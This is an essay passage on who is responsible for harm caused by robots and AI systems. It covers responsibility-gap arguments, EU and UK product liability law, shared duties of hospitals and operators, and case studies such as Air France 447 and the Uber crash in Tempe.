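Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, in effect offers a very general version of tracing. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself, except that a person must press a button to start each production cycle. Normally the robots build the car as planned, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the result. One day a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that differs from the blueprint. The person could neither foresee nor control this, and Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold them entirely responsible. But he denies that the robots decided anything. He argues that they ran a program that included the ability to adapt, and that they would have done nothing if nobody had started them.

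Calderonio then returns to Sparrow's officer, who chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that a machine working by itself might make errors. He thinks this is enough control for blame. Unlike children, who eventually stop depending on their parents, a machine always depends on someone to start it. He claims only that this may help to narrow the gap.

It probably narrows the gap less than he hopes. Foreseeing only that a machine may make errors is not enough for blame, as with the medicine robot's lamp. The person who presses the button may also know the least about the machine. A nurse who switches on the medicine robot in the morning does not know how its lamp works, and the designers, who do know, did not start the robot. One press can also start months of operation in a place that changes in the meantime. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions software agents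 that continue to operate after their owner has died, when the person who started them can no longer answer for what they do.

Calderonio also thinks that the gap matters much less if machines are not agents. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a "mirage" that people create by treating machines as partly responsible. It argues that a system that optimises some measure cannot bear responsibility, so all of it falls on designers, deployers and operators. But Matthias's argument does not need the machine to be an agent. He says explicitly that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Even if the robot cannot be responsible, it does not follow that any designer, deployer or operator did something wrong.

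*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over these agents, so it is hard to blame any one individual. But blame doesn't require complete control. Drivers on an icy road don't fully control their cars, for example, but they are still responsible for their speed.

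### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that having no one to blame is only one of the responsibility gaps that can arise, and that each gap has several causes.

A *culpability gap*, the kind Matthias described, opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. One example is an automated car crash that was avoidable, but that no individual could have predicted or prevented. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell the patient why it reached its diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from the authorities. For instance, some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors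 could not or would not explain its mistakes.

The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties before any harm occurs. Engineers and managers may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know it but lack the training or motivation. Of the gaps, this one bears most directly on the 2010 group's remark about thinking ahead. It can easily be mistaken for a culpability gap, because designers who never asked who uses a hospital's corridors will honestly say after an accident that they did not know, even though they could have found out.

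Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Trade secrets, outsourcing and long chains of contributors can also cause them, even in systems that don't learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that a new law or a more transparent program would be enough alone. They call for "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of machines, users and institutions to stay in line with human reasons and abilities.

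Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. On this they partly agree with Simpson and Müller, who compared robots with bridges in 2016. A bridge may collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that people could accept the same of robots if makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this close to begging the question, because it is still unclear what reasonable care means for a machine whose behaviour depends on so many parties. This is a good objection, but it raises a different problem from careful designers escaping blame. If nobody knows what reasonable care is, we cannot tell careful designers from careless ones.

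### The sceptics

Calderonio names Tigard (2021) and Königs (2022) as philosophers who reject the idea of a responsibility gap altogether. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Tigard develops a forward-looking, "corrective" kind of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) summarises one sceptical argument, that moral institutions are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of artefact. A book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues both that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

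The seizure on the ward supports the second doubt better than the first. Flexible institutions can investigate the accident, change the lamps and compensate the patient, but they cannot make anyone guilty, so a gap in blame remains. It is less clear whether this gap matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can easily avoid blame will take less care, that victims will be less likely to be compensated, and that the public will look for a scapegoat. These dangers are real if designers can plead unpredictability whenever they like, but much smaller if only designers who can show they took reasonable care can use that excuse and victims are compensated anyway.

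Other recent replies deny that technology causes the problem. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces it to how we think about responsibility. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to "many hands", where many people each contribute a little to an outcome, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. "Many hands" explains how a crash can be avoidable even though no individual could have prevented it. Suppose the sensor team, the braking team and the hospital each allow a small margin of error that is acceptable by itself, but the margins together cause a collision. No individual was careless, but the firm can be criticised if it gave nobody the job of adding up the margins.

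Matthias later discussed the gap in terms that had little to do with prediction, telling The Irish Times (2023) that society would have to confront big technology firms and wealthy people who can afford to break the rules. His complaint concerns people who escape a responsibility they plainly have, which is a different problem from harm for which nobody is responsible.

### When nobody was at fault

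People do look for someone to blame. In two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people, Lima and colleagues found that participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes another experiment, based on publicised AI failures. Participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when the failure involved a moral violation, but did not attribute more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Bryson and her colleagues feared that companies would exploit this confusion. The finding shows that people readily blame the machine, but doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame.

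A philosopher's example suggests that people can justifiably demand an explanation even for accidental harm. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him, we would think him callous. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the driver is answerable to the parents although he did nothing wrong, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He must explain himself if they ask, though it may be enough to say that he did his best and failed. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed to an accident with an AI system all owe the victim an answer, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others see.

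He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and a lot depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. But it fits the seizure well. The designers had a duty to guard against seizures, and their lamp helped cause one, so they owe the patient an account of what they knew and what precautions they took. Even Matthias allows that holding people responsible can mean expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, which the designers can do.

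A demand for someone to blame, by contrast, is justified only if someone was at fault. If nobody was, blaming anyone would be unjust, so the patient, though harmed, has no justified demand for blame.

Sparrow's bombing case is harder. The dead soldiers' families have lost people to what looks like a crime, and an explanation of how the software weighed the burden of guarding prisoners would hardly satisfy them. But an army that sends out a weapon knowing it may choose to kill people who have surrendered takes a risk it has no right to take, and those who approved the weapon deserve blame for that. Recklessness is still a lesser wrong than murder, and the families may feel that only a murderer's punishment would fit. No way of assigning responsibility after the event would give them that, which is a good reason to follow Sparrow's advice not to use the weapon.

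The patient on the ward has no such grievance, but she may have a broken hip and be out of work for months. An honest explanation from the designers will not pay for her treatment or replace her lost wages.

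## The view that makers should pay even for harm they could not foresee

*Strict liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Under such a rule, the patient who broke her hip would have to show only that the medicine robot was defective and that the defect injured her, not that its designers had been careless. European countries have had a rule of this kind for products since the 1980s, and the EU has now rewritten it with software and learning machines in mind. But most of these countries exempt a maker if nobody at the time could have discovered the defect. The law therefore does not make firms pay for all the harm they could not foresee, and people disagree about whether it should go further.

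### Why the maker should pay

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California upheld the claim of Gladys Escola, a waitress injured when a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand. The majority inferred that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but wanted to hold the company liable whether or not it had been negligent. His opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* contains most of the arguments people still use. He argued that an injured person can seldom find out what went wrong in a factory, and that the loss may ruin her, while the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. He also wrote that a manufacturer "can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others", which the public cannot do.

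That last remark suits robots in changing surroundings rather well, because it applies even if the maker could not have foreseen the first accident, as long as the maker is best placed to prevent the next one.

The argument about insurance doesn't depend on foresight either, because an insurer only has to know roughly how often unexpected accidents happen, not what they will be. Suppose a firm runs 5,000 delivery robots on the streets, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of injuring someone in a way nobody expected. The firm can expect one such injury every two years. If each injury costs £200,000 in compensation, the average is £20 per robot per year. Customers would hardly notice this in the price, but a single injured pedestrian could not easily bear a £200,000 loss.

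But the calculation assumes that accidents happen independently. Robots of one model run the same software, so if something that confuses one of them appears in fifty cities in the same spring, it will probably confuse them all. Insurers find it much harder to cover losses that occur together, and they have few past cases to help them estimate how often this will happen.

Economists add an argument about incentives, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980. If firms pay only for negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider running fewer robots or keeping them out of crowded streets. A strictly liable firm does, because it pays for those accidents too. Strict liability cannot make anyone take a specific precaution against a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can encourage general precautions, such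 as lower speeds, closer monitoring and research into what the robots fail to notice.

Another argument is the principle, which Marino and Tamburrini cite, that whoever takes the benefits should bear the burdens. By itself this does not single out the maker, since others benefit too: the hospital saves on porters and patients get their medicines sooner. But a maker that has to pay will raise its prices, so the hospital will bear part of the cost too. The principle works best as a reason not to leave the whole loss with one injured person.

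### From the 1985 directive to the 2024 directive

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) requires member states to make producers liable, under national law, for damage caused by defects in their products. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps this structure but changes most of the details that matter for robots.

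The 1985 directive covers movable goods and electricity. This plainly includes robots, but lawyers disagreed about whether it included software supplied separately. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. If a robot's maker builds in another firm's navigation program and the program is defective, a hospital patient injured as a result can now sue either firm. The new rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a robot it sells can still be liable for the robot.

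Under both directives, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Under the new one, a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, for example because it breaches the safety rules that apply before sale. The expected level of safety is what the public may reasonably expect, not what the particular victim expected. Strict liability therefore does not make a maker pay for every accident. If a robot stops correctly and someone trips over it in broad daylight, the robot may not be defective.

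Courts must consider all the circumstances. The 1985 directive mentions how the maker presented the product, what use one could reasonably expect, and when the maker put it into circulation. Article 7 of the 2024 directive has a longer list, which includes the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. A recital in the directive's explanatory introduction explains that people may legitimately expect makers to design software to prevent dangerous behaviour, so a maker who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

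The recital is close to a direct answer to Matthias, because it does not excuse designers for giving up control to a learning machine's environment. But recitals only guide interpretation, and the injured person's claim still requires a defect. The recital also concerns changes in the robot rather than in its surroundings. When a robot that never learns drives into a new glass door, a court has to rely on the more general parts of Article 7, such as the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

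Changing environments matter more in the rules about timing. Article 7 of the 1985 directive lets a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This made sense for a kettle, which the maker no longer controls once it is sold. Under the 2024 directive, a product remains within the "manufacturer's control" for as long as the maker can supply software updates, directly or through somebody else. Courts must then consider when that control ended, rather than when the product was sold.

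Under Article 11(2), the maker can still argue that the defect arose later, unless the defect comes from something within the maker's control that is software, an update, a connected digital service, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A recital explains that the directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates, but the maker must pay if the lack of one makes the product defective and somebody gets hurt. If the maker supplies the update and the owner fails to install it, the maker is not liable for its absence.

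### Proof, and risks that nobody knew about

Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult and expensive. The 1985 directive leaves this burden entirely with the injured person. Under Article 9 of the 2024 directive, a person who presents a plausible claim can have the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances. Once the defect is clear, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

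Article 10(4) goes further when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court then presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the injured person shows that this is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

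The makers' main protection against liability for unforeseeable harm is the *development risks defence*. Under Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive, a maker does not pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular maker knew or what others in its industry usually did. The 2024 directive keeps the defence, but the maker must also prove that nobody could have discovered the defect for as long as the maker could still update the product.

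The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) shows how narrow the defence can be. People who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued under the law that implemented the 1985 directive. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to find it in a particular bag. The judge still refused the defence because the risk itself was known.

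It is unclear how to apply this to robots. Everyone who builds them knows that a robot may fail when it meets something new. The defence will almost never succeed if a court treats that general weakness as the defect, but it may succeed quite often if the defect is a failure with a particular object or in a particular setting. The directives do not settle how broadly a court should describe a defect, though this could determine who pays.

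Member states may also drop the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg rejected it for all products, while Spain rejected it for food and medicines. Article 18 of the 2024 directive lets states keep these exceptions. They can introduce new ones only for specific categories of product, and the new exceptions must be proportionate and serve a public interest. A country could therefore try to remove the defence for pavement robots, but not for all products.

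### Which robots the new rules cover

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. As first printed, the directive applied to products from "after 9 December 2026" and the old one to products from before that date, so neither covered products from 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the date to 8 December.

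Robots sold earlier remain under the old rules, so for some years two identical robots may fall under different laws. A substantial modification can bring an old robot under the new rules. According to the recitals, such a modification may come from a software update or from an AI system's continued learning. Under both directives, the right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. A substantial modification starts a new period, and the 2024 directive allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

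Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their own laws. In June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, including Germany, Poland and Sweden. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. A directive does not by itself create duties for private firms, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on the old national law. Courts must read that law in line with the directive, but only as far as the law's wording allows.

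### A new kind of street barrier

Suppose a firm sells a robot that delivers parcels along pavements. Its sensors detect the solid plastic barriers that surround roadworks. Two years later, a city switches to barriers made of thin cables strung between posts, because the wind does not blow them over. The robot fails to detect the cables, drives into them and pulls a post down on a passer-by, who breaks her wrist. Nobody made cable barriers when the firm sold the robot. The robot has not changed since then, although the firm can still send it updates.

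If the firm sold the robot in 2025, the 1985 directive applies. The firm will argue that the court should judge the robot by what people could expect in 2025, when it stopped for every barrier in use. The passer-by will reply that people could already expect a robot to stop when something blocked its way, whatever it was made of. If the court agrees with her, the robot was defective from the start and she has a good claim, although she has to prove the technical facts herself. If the court agrees with the firm, her claim under the directive fails, even if dozens of these robots had already hit cable barriers and the firm had done nothing about it. She could then sue for negligence under national law, but she would have to prove fault.

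If the firm sold the same model in 2027, she would have a better claim. The firm would still control the robot through updates, so the court could consider what people expected on the day of the accident, when cable barriers were an ordinary part of the street. It could also order the firm to hand over the robot's records. Driving into a barrier on an ordinary pavement might also count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would have to presume a defect. If earlier collisions had shown that the robot needed an update, the firm could not argue in its defence that the defect arose after the sale.

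The directives therefore differ most over an accident that follows a warning. Suppose instead that hers was the first collision anywhere between a robot and a cable barrier. The result is then less certain under both directives, but the development risks defence would probably fail. Engineers already knew that some sensors miss thin objects, so a test could have revealed the weakness, even if a careful designer had no reason to run it on a barrier that did not yet exist. Under strict liability, the firm would then have to pay even though it may have been reasonably careful, because existing knowledge was enough to discover the defect.

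If detecting the cables would have required a better sensor, the firm can still argue under the new rules that no software update was missing. The passer-by could answer that an update might have slowed the robot near roadworks or kept it away from them. The firm would not have to pay for the robot itself under either directive, because both exclude damage to the defective product.

### Proposals for Britain

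The 2024 directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still implements the old one. Northern Ireland has to follow the new directive, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on reform. It runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to act on them.

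The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes that the law treat software and AI systems as products, give courts a clearer framework for deciding what is defective, and clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. The commission accepts that people have found it hard to prove defects and causation in complex technical cases. For exceptionally difficult cases, it proposes a presumption of defect that the maker could rebut, and a way of sharing the risk. According to Mondaq, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving the defect.

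For the passer-by with the broken wrist, this might mean half her compensation without a long dispute about how the robot's software worked. It would do less for people injured by a defect nobody could have discovered, because the commission wants to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the consultation paper's reasons for strict liability, which are that makers can absorb and spread losses better than consumers and that injured people struggle to obtain evidence. The first reason applies equally well to undiscoverable defects, so the commission needs another reason to keep the defence for them, presumably that it doesn't want to discourage new products.

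### American law and foreseeable risks

Traynor made his arguments in California, but American law on defective designs now often depends on what the maker could foresee. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement is not itself law, and states differ, with some also considering what consumers expect, as European courts do.

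Under the Restatement's test, the passer-by would have to propose a better design, perhaps a bumper that stops the robot on contact, and show that the risk was foreseeable. A collision with some object that the sensors miss was certainly foreseeable, even though a collision with a cable barrier was not. If the court accepted the broader description of the risk, she would probably win, because a bumper is cheap. In this respect the test resembles negligence, although it is called strict liability.

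Makers also have fewer duties after a sale under the Restatement. A seller may have to warn users about a danger it discovers later, if a reasonable seller would do so. But it is generally not liable for failing to recall a product unless the government has ordered a recall or the seller has begun one and handled it carelessly. A firm that learned about cable barriers and warned its customers might have met its duties under the Restatement, but under the 2024 directive it might still have to pay for harm caused by the missing update.

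At least one American court briefly adopted the view that makers should pay for unforeseeable harm. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody had known of the danger when they sold their products. It reasoned that the companies could spread the cost and that the victims should not bear it. Two years later, in a case about a drug that discoloured a child's teeth, the same court limited that ruling to the circumstances of *Beshada*.

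### Whether it would discourage useful robots

The law firm Freshfields (2025) told the Law Commission that dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive for investment and innovation. This concern is plausible, but it is a prediction from a firm that advises businesses. The usual reply is that strict liability only moves the cost of an injury from the injured person to the maker, and that perhaps nobody should sell a robot whose revenue cannot cover the harm it does.

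That reply leaves out benefits that the maker cannot charge for. If a driverless car prevents crashes that human drivers would have caused, many of the people it saves have never paid the maker, but the maker would still pay for crashes caused by the car's defects. Heavy liability could therefore delay a machine that makes the streets safer overall. Under the expectation test, the maker pays only if there is a defect, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

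Uncertainty may discourage firms as much as liability does. According to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), good rules would let insurers price the risks of new technology properly and so increase confidence in the market. This supports clear rules, but not necessarily strict ones. Finland and Luxembourg have managed without the development risks defence, which suggests that abolishing it need not be disastrous. But both countries are small, and most firms design for a much larger market, so this does not show what would happen if the whole EU abolished the defence.

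### When the defence lets unforeseeability back in

Other critics think the law protects makers too well. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, complains that a maker like Tesla could use Britain's version of the defence with "relative ease". The British wording looks generous, because it refers to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". In the 1997 case, the European Commission argued that this wording was too lenient, but the court was not persuaded that British judges would apply it wrongly. Under the strict reading of the defence and the blood transfusion case, a maker cannot escape liability merely because a problem is new to its industry, so Bevan's claim seems too strong for most robot accidents.

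But the objection is right about the seizure on the ward. If the court defines the defect as the lamp's danger to some patients on the new drug, the maker can prove that nobody could have discovered it. In most EU countries, and in Britain, the patient with the broken hip would then get nothing from the maker. In Finland or Luxembourg she would have a much better chance of compensation. After doctors reported her seizure, the maker would know of the danger and could change the lamp with an update, so it could not use this defence against the next patient.

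The exception for undiscoverable dangers makes the compensation rules similar to the rules of blame in the cases that strict liability was supposed to resolve. The first victim of such a danger bears her own loss, although she is no better able to afford it than the second victim. If firms should pay because they can spread the cost, it is hard to see why she should go uncompensated. Defenders of the exception must argue that unlimited liability for unknown dangers would stop firms from making useful products, or that insurers could not cover it. Both claims are empirical, and the second is more convincing for a fault that affects every robot at once than for a single fall in a hospital.

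### Payment without blame

Compensation is not punishment, so a firm can fairly be made to pay it even when it did nothing wrong. The firm can buy insurance, include the premium in its price and truthfully tell the public that its engineers were careful. It also knew the rule when it decided to sell robots, whereas the injured person usually made no comparable choice, particularly if she was only walking past.

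For the same reason, strict liability cannot establish the moral half of the 2010 group's claim that humans are always responsible. Payment also does not automatically give victims the explanation that Kiener thinks they deserve. A firm might prefer to pay quickly so that nobody examines its decisions, and a rich firm might treat injuries as an ordinary business expense. Careless designers can still face negligence claims and criminal charges where strict liability applies, but victims who have already been paid have less reason to pursue them.

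In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove as well. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would not have helped the patient on the ward, since nobody was at fault. People with a complaint against a careless operator might have benefited, but they now have to rely on national negligence rules.

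Product liability makes compensation simpler to get by directing the claim at the maker and a few other firms in the supply chain. In the barrier case, the city changed its barriers without telling robot operators, and the delivery company may have kept its robots running after a near miss. Under both directives, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the passer-by, though national law may let the maker recover part of this from the city or the delivery company afterwards. She can therefore get full compensation before anyone has worked out what the city or the delivery company should have done.

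## The view that users, operators and institutions share the responsibility

The city that changed its barriers had chosen the new design and knew which streets would get it and when. The robot's maker did not know this. Other people create much of the environment a robot operates in. Hospitals decide how many nurses work at night, councils dig up pavements, and shopkeepers put out signs. On the fourth view of responsibility, designers therefore cannot be the only ones with a duty to think ahead. The 2010 group had already said that the people who buy and use robots have duties too, and a philosopher later showed, in a commentary on the group's rules, how much might depend on those duties.

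### A robot that works perfectly

Hospital patients, especially elderly ones, often become dehydrated, sometimes because they have trouble reaching or managing a drink. Boddington imagines a robot that helps them drink without ever spilling anything, scalding anyone or giving a patient too much. Patients drink more, and some wet the bed more often. Staff respond by fitting catheters, and some patients develop incontinence from which people rarely recover. They may then need specialist accommodation, and they occupy hospital beds while they wait for it. Other patients fall and hurt themselves getting up to go to the toilet.

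An engineer who inspected this robot after a fall would find nothing wrong with it. Boddington thinks the problem is worst when a robot is particularly good at its task, because efficiency in one part of a hospital can cause trouble in another.

The designer, the nurses and the hospital could each have foreseen part of the problem. The designer could measure how much more patients drank and at what hours, and could expect them to need the toilet more often. But the designer probably did not know how long a patient on this ward waits for help at three in the morning. The nurses knew that, as well as which patients try to get up alone and how tempting a catheter is when the night shift is short of staff. However, a nurse who changes four wet beds in a night cannot tell whether the robot is the cause, and she seldom learns what happens to patients after they leave. The hospital sets staffing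 levels and has the figures on falls, catheters and delayed discharges. If anyone had thought to ask, it could have compared wards with and without the robot.

Boddington supports her example with nursing and medical research on continence and falls from 2009 and 2010. The relevant facts were therefore in print before anyone built such a robot, and the designers could have learned them by talking to a continence nurse. In the case of the seizure caused by the flashing lamp, by contrast, nobody knew of the danger. Sharing responsibility is a good remedy when one party lacks knowledge that another has, but it helps much less when nobody has that knowledge.

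Boddington asks for careful testing where the robot will be used, and for designers and users to discuss the results so that they can combine what they know. She thinks social scientists may have to observe the ward as well, since some of its most important work is hard to see. A trial on two wards would probably reveal the wet beds and the falls within weeks, though lasting incontinence would take longer to show. But a trial only tests the robot under the ward's conditions at the time. If the hospital cuts its night staff a year later, patients will wait longer for help and more of them will get up alone. The designer will not hear about the cut unless the hospital has agreed to report such changes.

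### Where the assistant's duties go

Before the robot arrived, a health care assistant might have helped the patient drink. While doing so, she could also notice that he was more confused than yesterday, ask whether he needed the toilet, and keep him company for a minute. Perhaps nobody wrote these tasks down. Boddington points out that lower-grade staff do much of this work, so the managers who buy the robot may not know about it.

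She draws a consequence from rule 2 that the 2010 group did not mention. If humans are responsible agents and robots are not, replacing a person with a robot removes a responsible agent from the ward. Unless somebody else takes over the assistant's responsibilities, people will overlook them. People may also come to see a caring task as a technical one, and a lack of diligence as difficulty in operating a machine.

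Boddington does not think this excuses designers. She rejects the idea that buyers are on their own once they have opened the box. She wants designers to help hospitals work out how a robot will disrupt them, and to respect a ward's own rules and customs as well as the law. She doubts that it is realistic to name one person responsible for a robot in such a place, as rule 5 requires. But she doesn't provide a way to divide the work, and says that whether a particular problem belongs to the designer, the user or both depends on the case.

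### Control as something to design

Meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci called for, offers a partial answer. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues explain both conditions and try to turn them into requirements engineers can use.

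Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. A robot that keeps offering patients water at three in the morning, when nobody is free to help them to the toilet, fails this condition because it responds to their hydration and to nothing else a nurse would consider. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

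Critics have complained that the idea is vague and gives designers little guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties:

- The system has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it ought to operate.
- The people and the machines in it have compatible representations of what is going on.
- Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
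- Explicit links connect what the machine does to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

The first property extends an idea from the car industry. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a vehicle's makers intend it to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits to these technical ones. The drinks robot can work at night, but perhaps it shouldn't on a ward with fewer than a certain number of staff. A hospital could easily enforce that limit, but somebody first has to realise that staffing matters. The property is therefore only as good as the designers' knowledge of the ward, so Boddington's tests still apply to them.

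The third property matters most for sharing responsibility fairly. It rules out making a nurse responsible for the robot if she cannot switch it off or if nobody has taught her what it does. A hospital can check this before buying a robot by asking what each person on its list would know about the robot's behaviour and what they could do about it.

The tracing condition fits the drinks robot less well. It requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, but the designer had most of the technical understanding and the nurses had most of the moral understanding. A team could perhaps satisfy the condition collectively if its members talk to each other.

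### The person nearest the accident

Giving operators a share of responsibility can also harm them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term compares the nearest human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

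One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle soon became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering it were a mistake.

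The French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a bad handover can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

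Elish argues that the pilots got more of the blame than their share of the control justified, not that they flew well. She contrasts their case with that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known what was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has looked at the design.

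All this is a warning about how people assign blame, but whether a particular operator deserves blame depends on what that operator could have done.

### The Tempe crash

Elish discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, but she wrote before the investigation and the prosecution had finished. The NTSB's final report is detailed enough to show who knew what, although the agency does not assign blame and US law keeps its reports out of civil trials.

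The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could sometimes predict a crossing if it had classified someone as a pedestrian and kept track of them.

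People who worked for Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there and elsewhere. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. The company trained its drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but left jaywalkers out of its software. Uber had foreseen the danger, and the NTSB wrote that it had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk".

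Uber's design relied on the driver to handle emergencies. When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the driver during that second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the rest.

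The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a police test at the same hour of the night, an officer approaching in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Vasquez was in a much better position to avoid a crash than the pilots of Flight 447.

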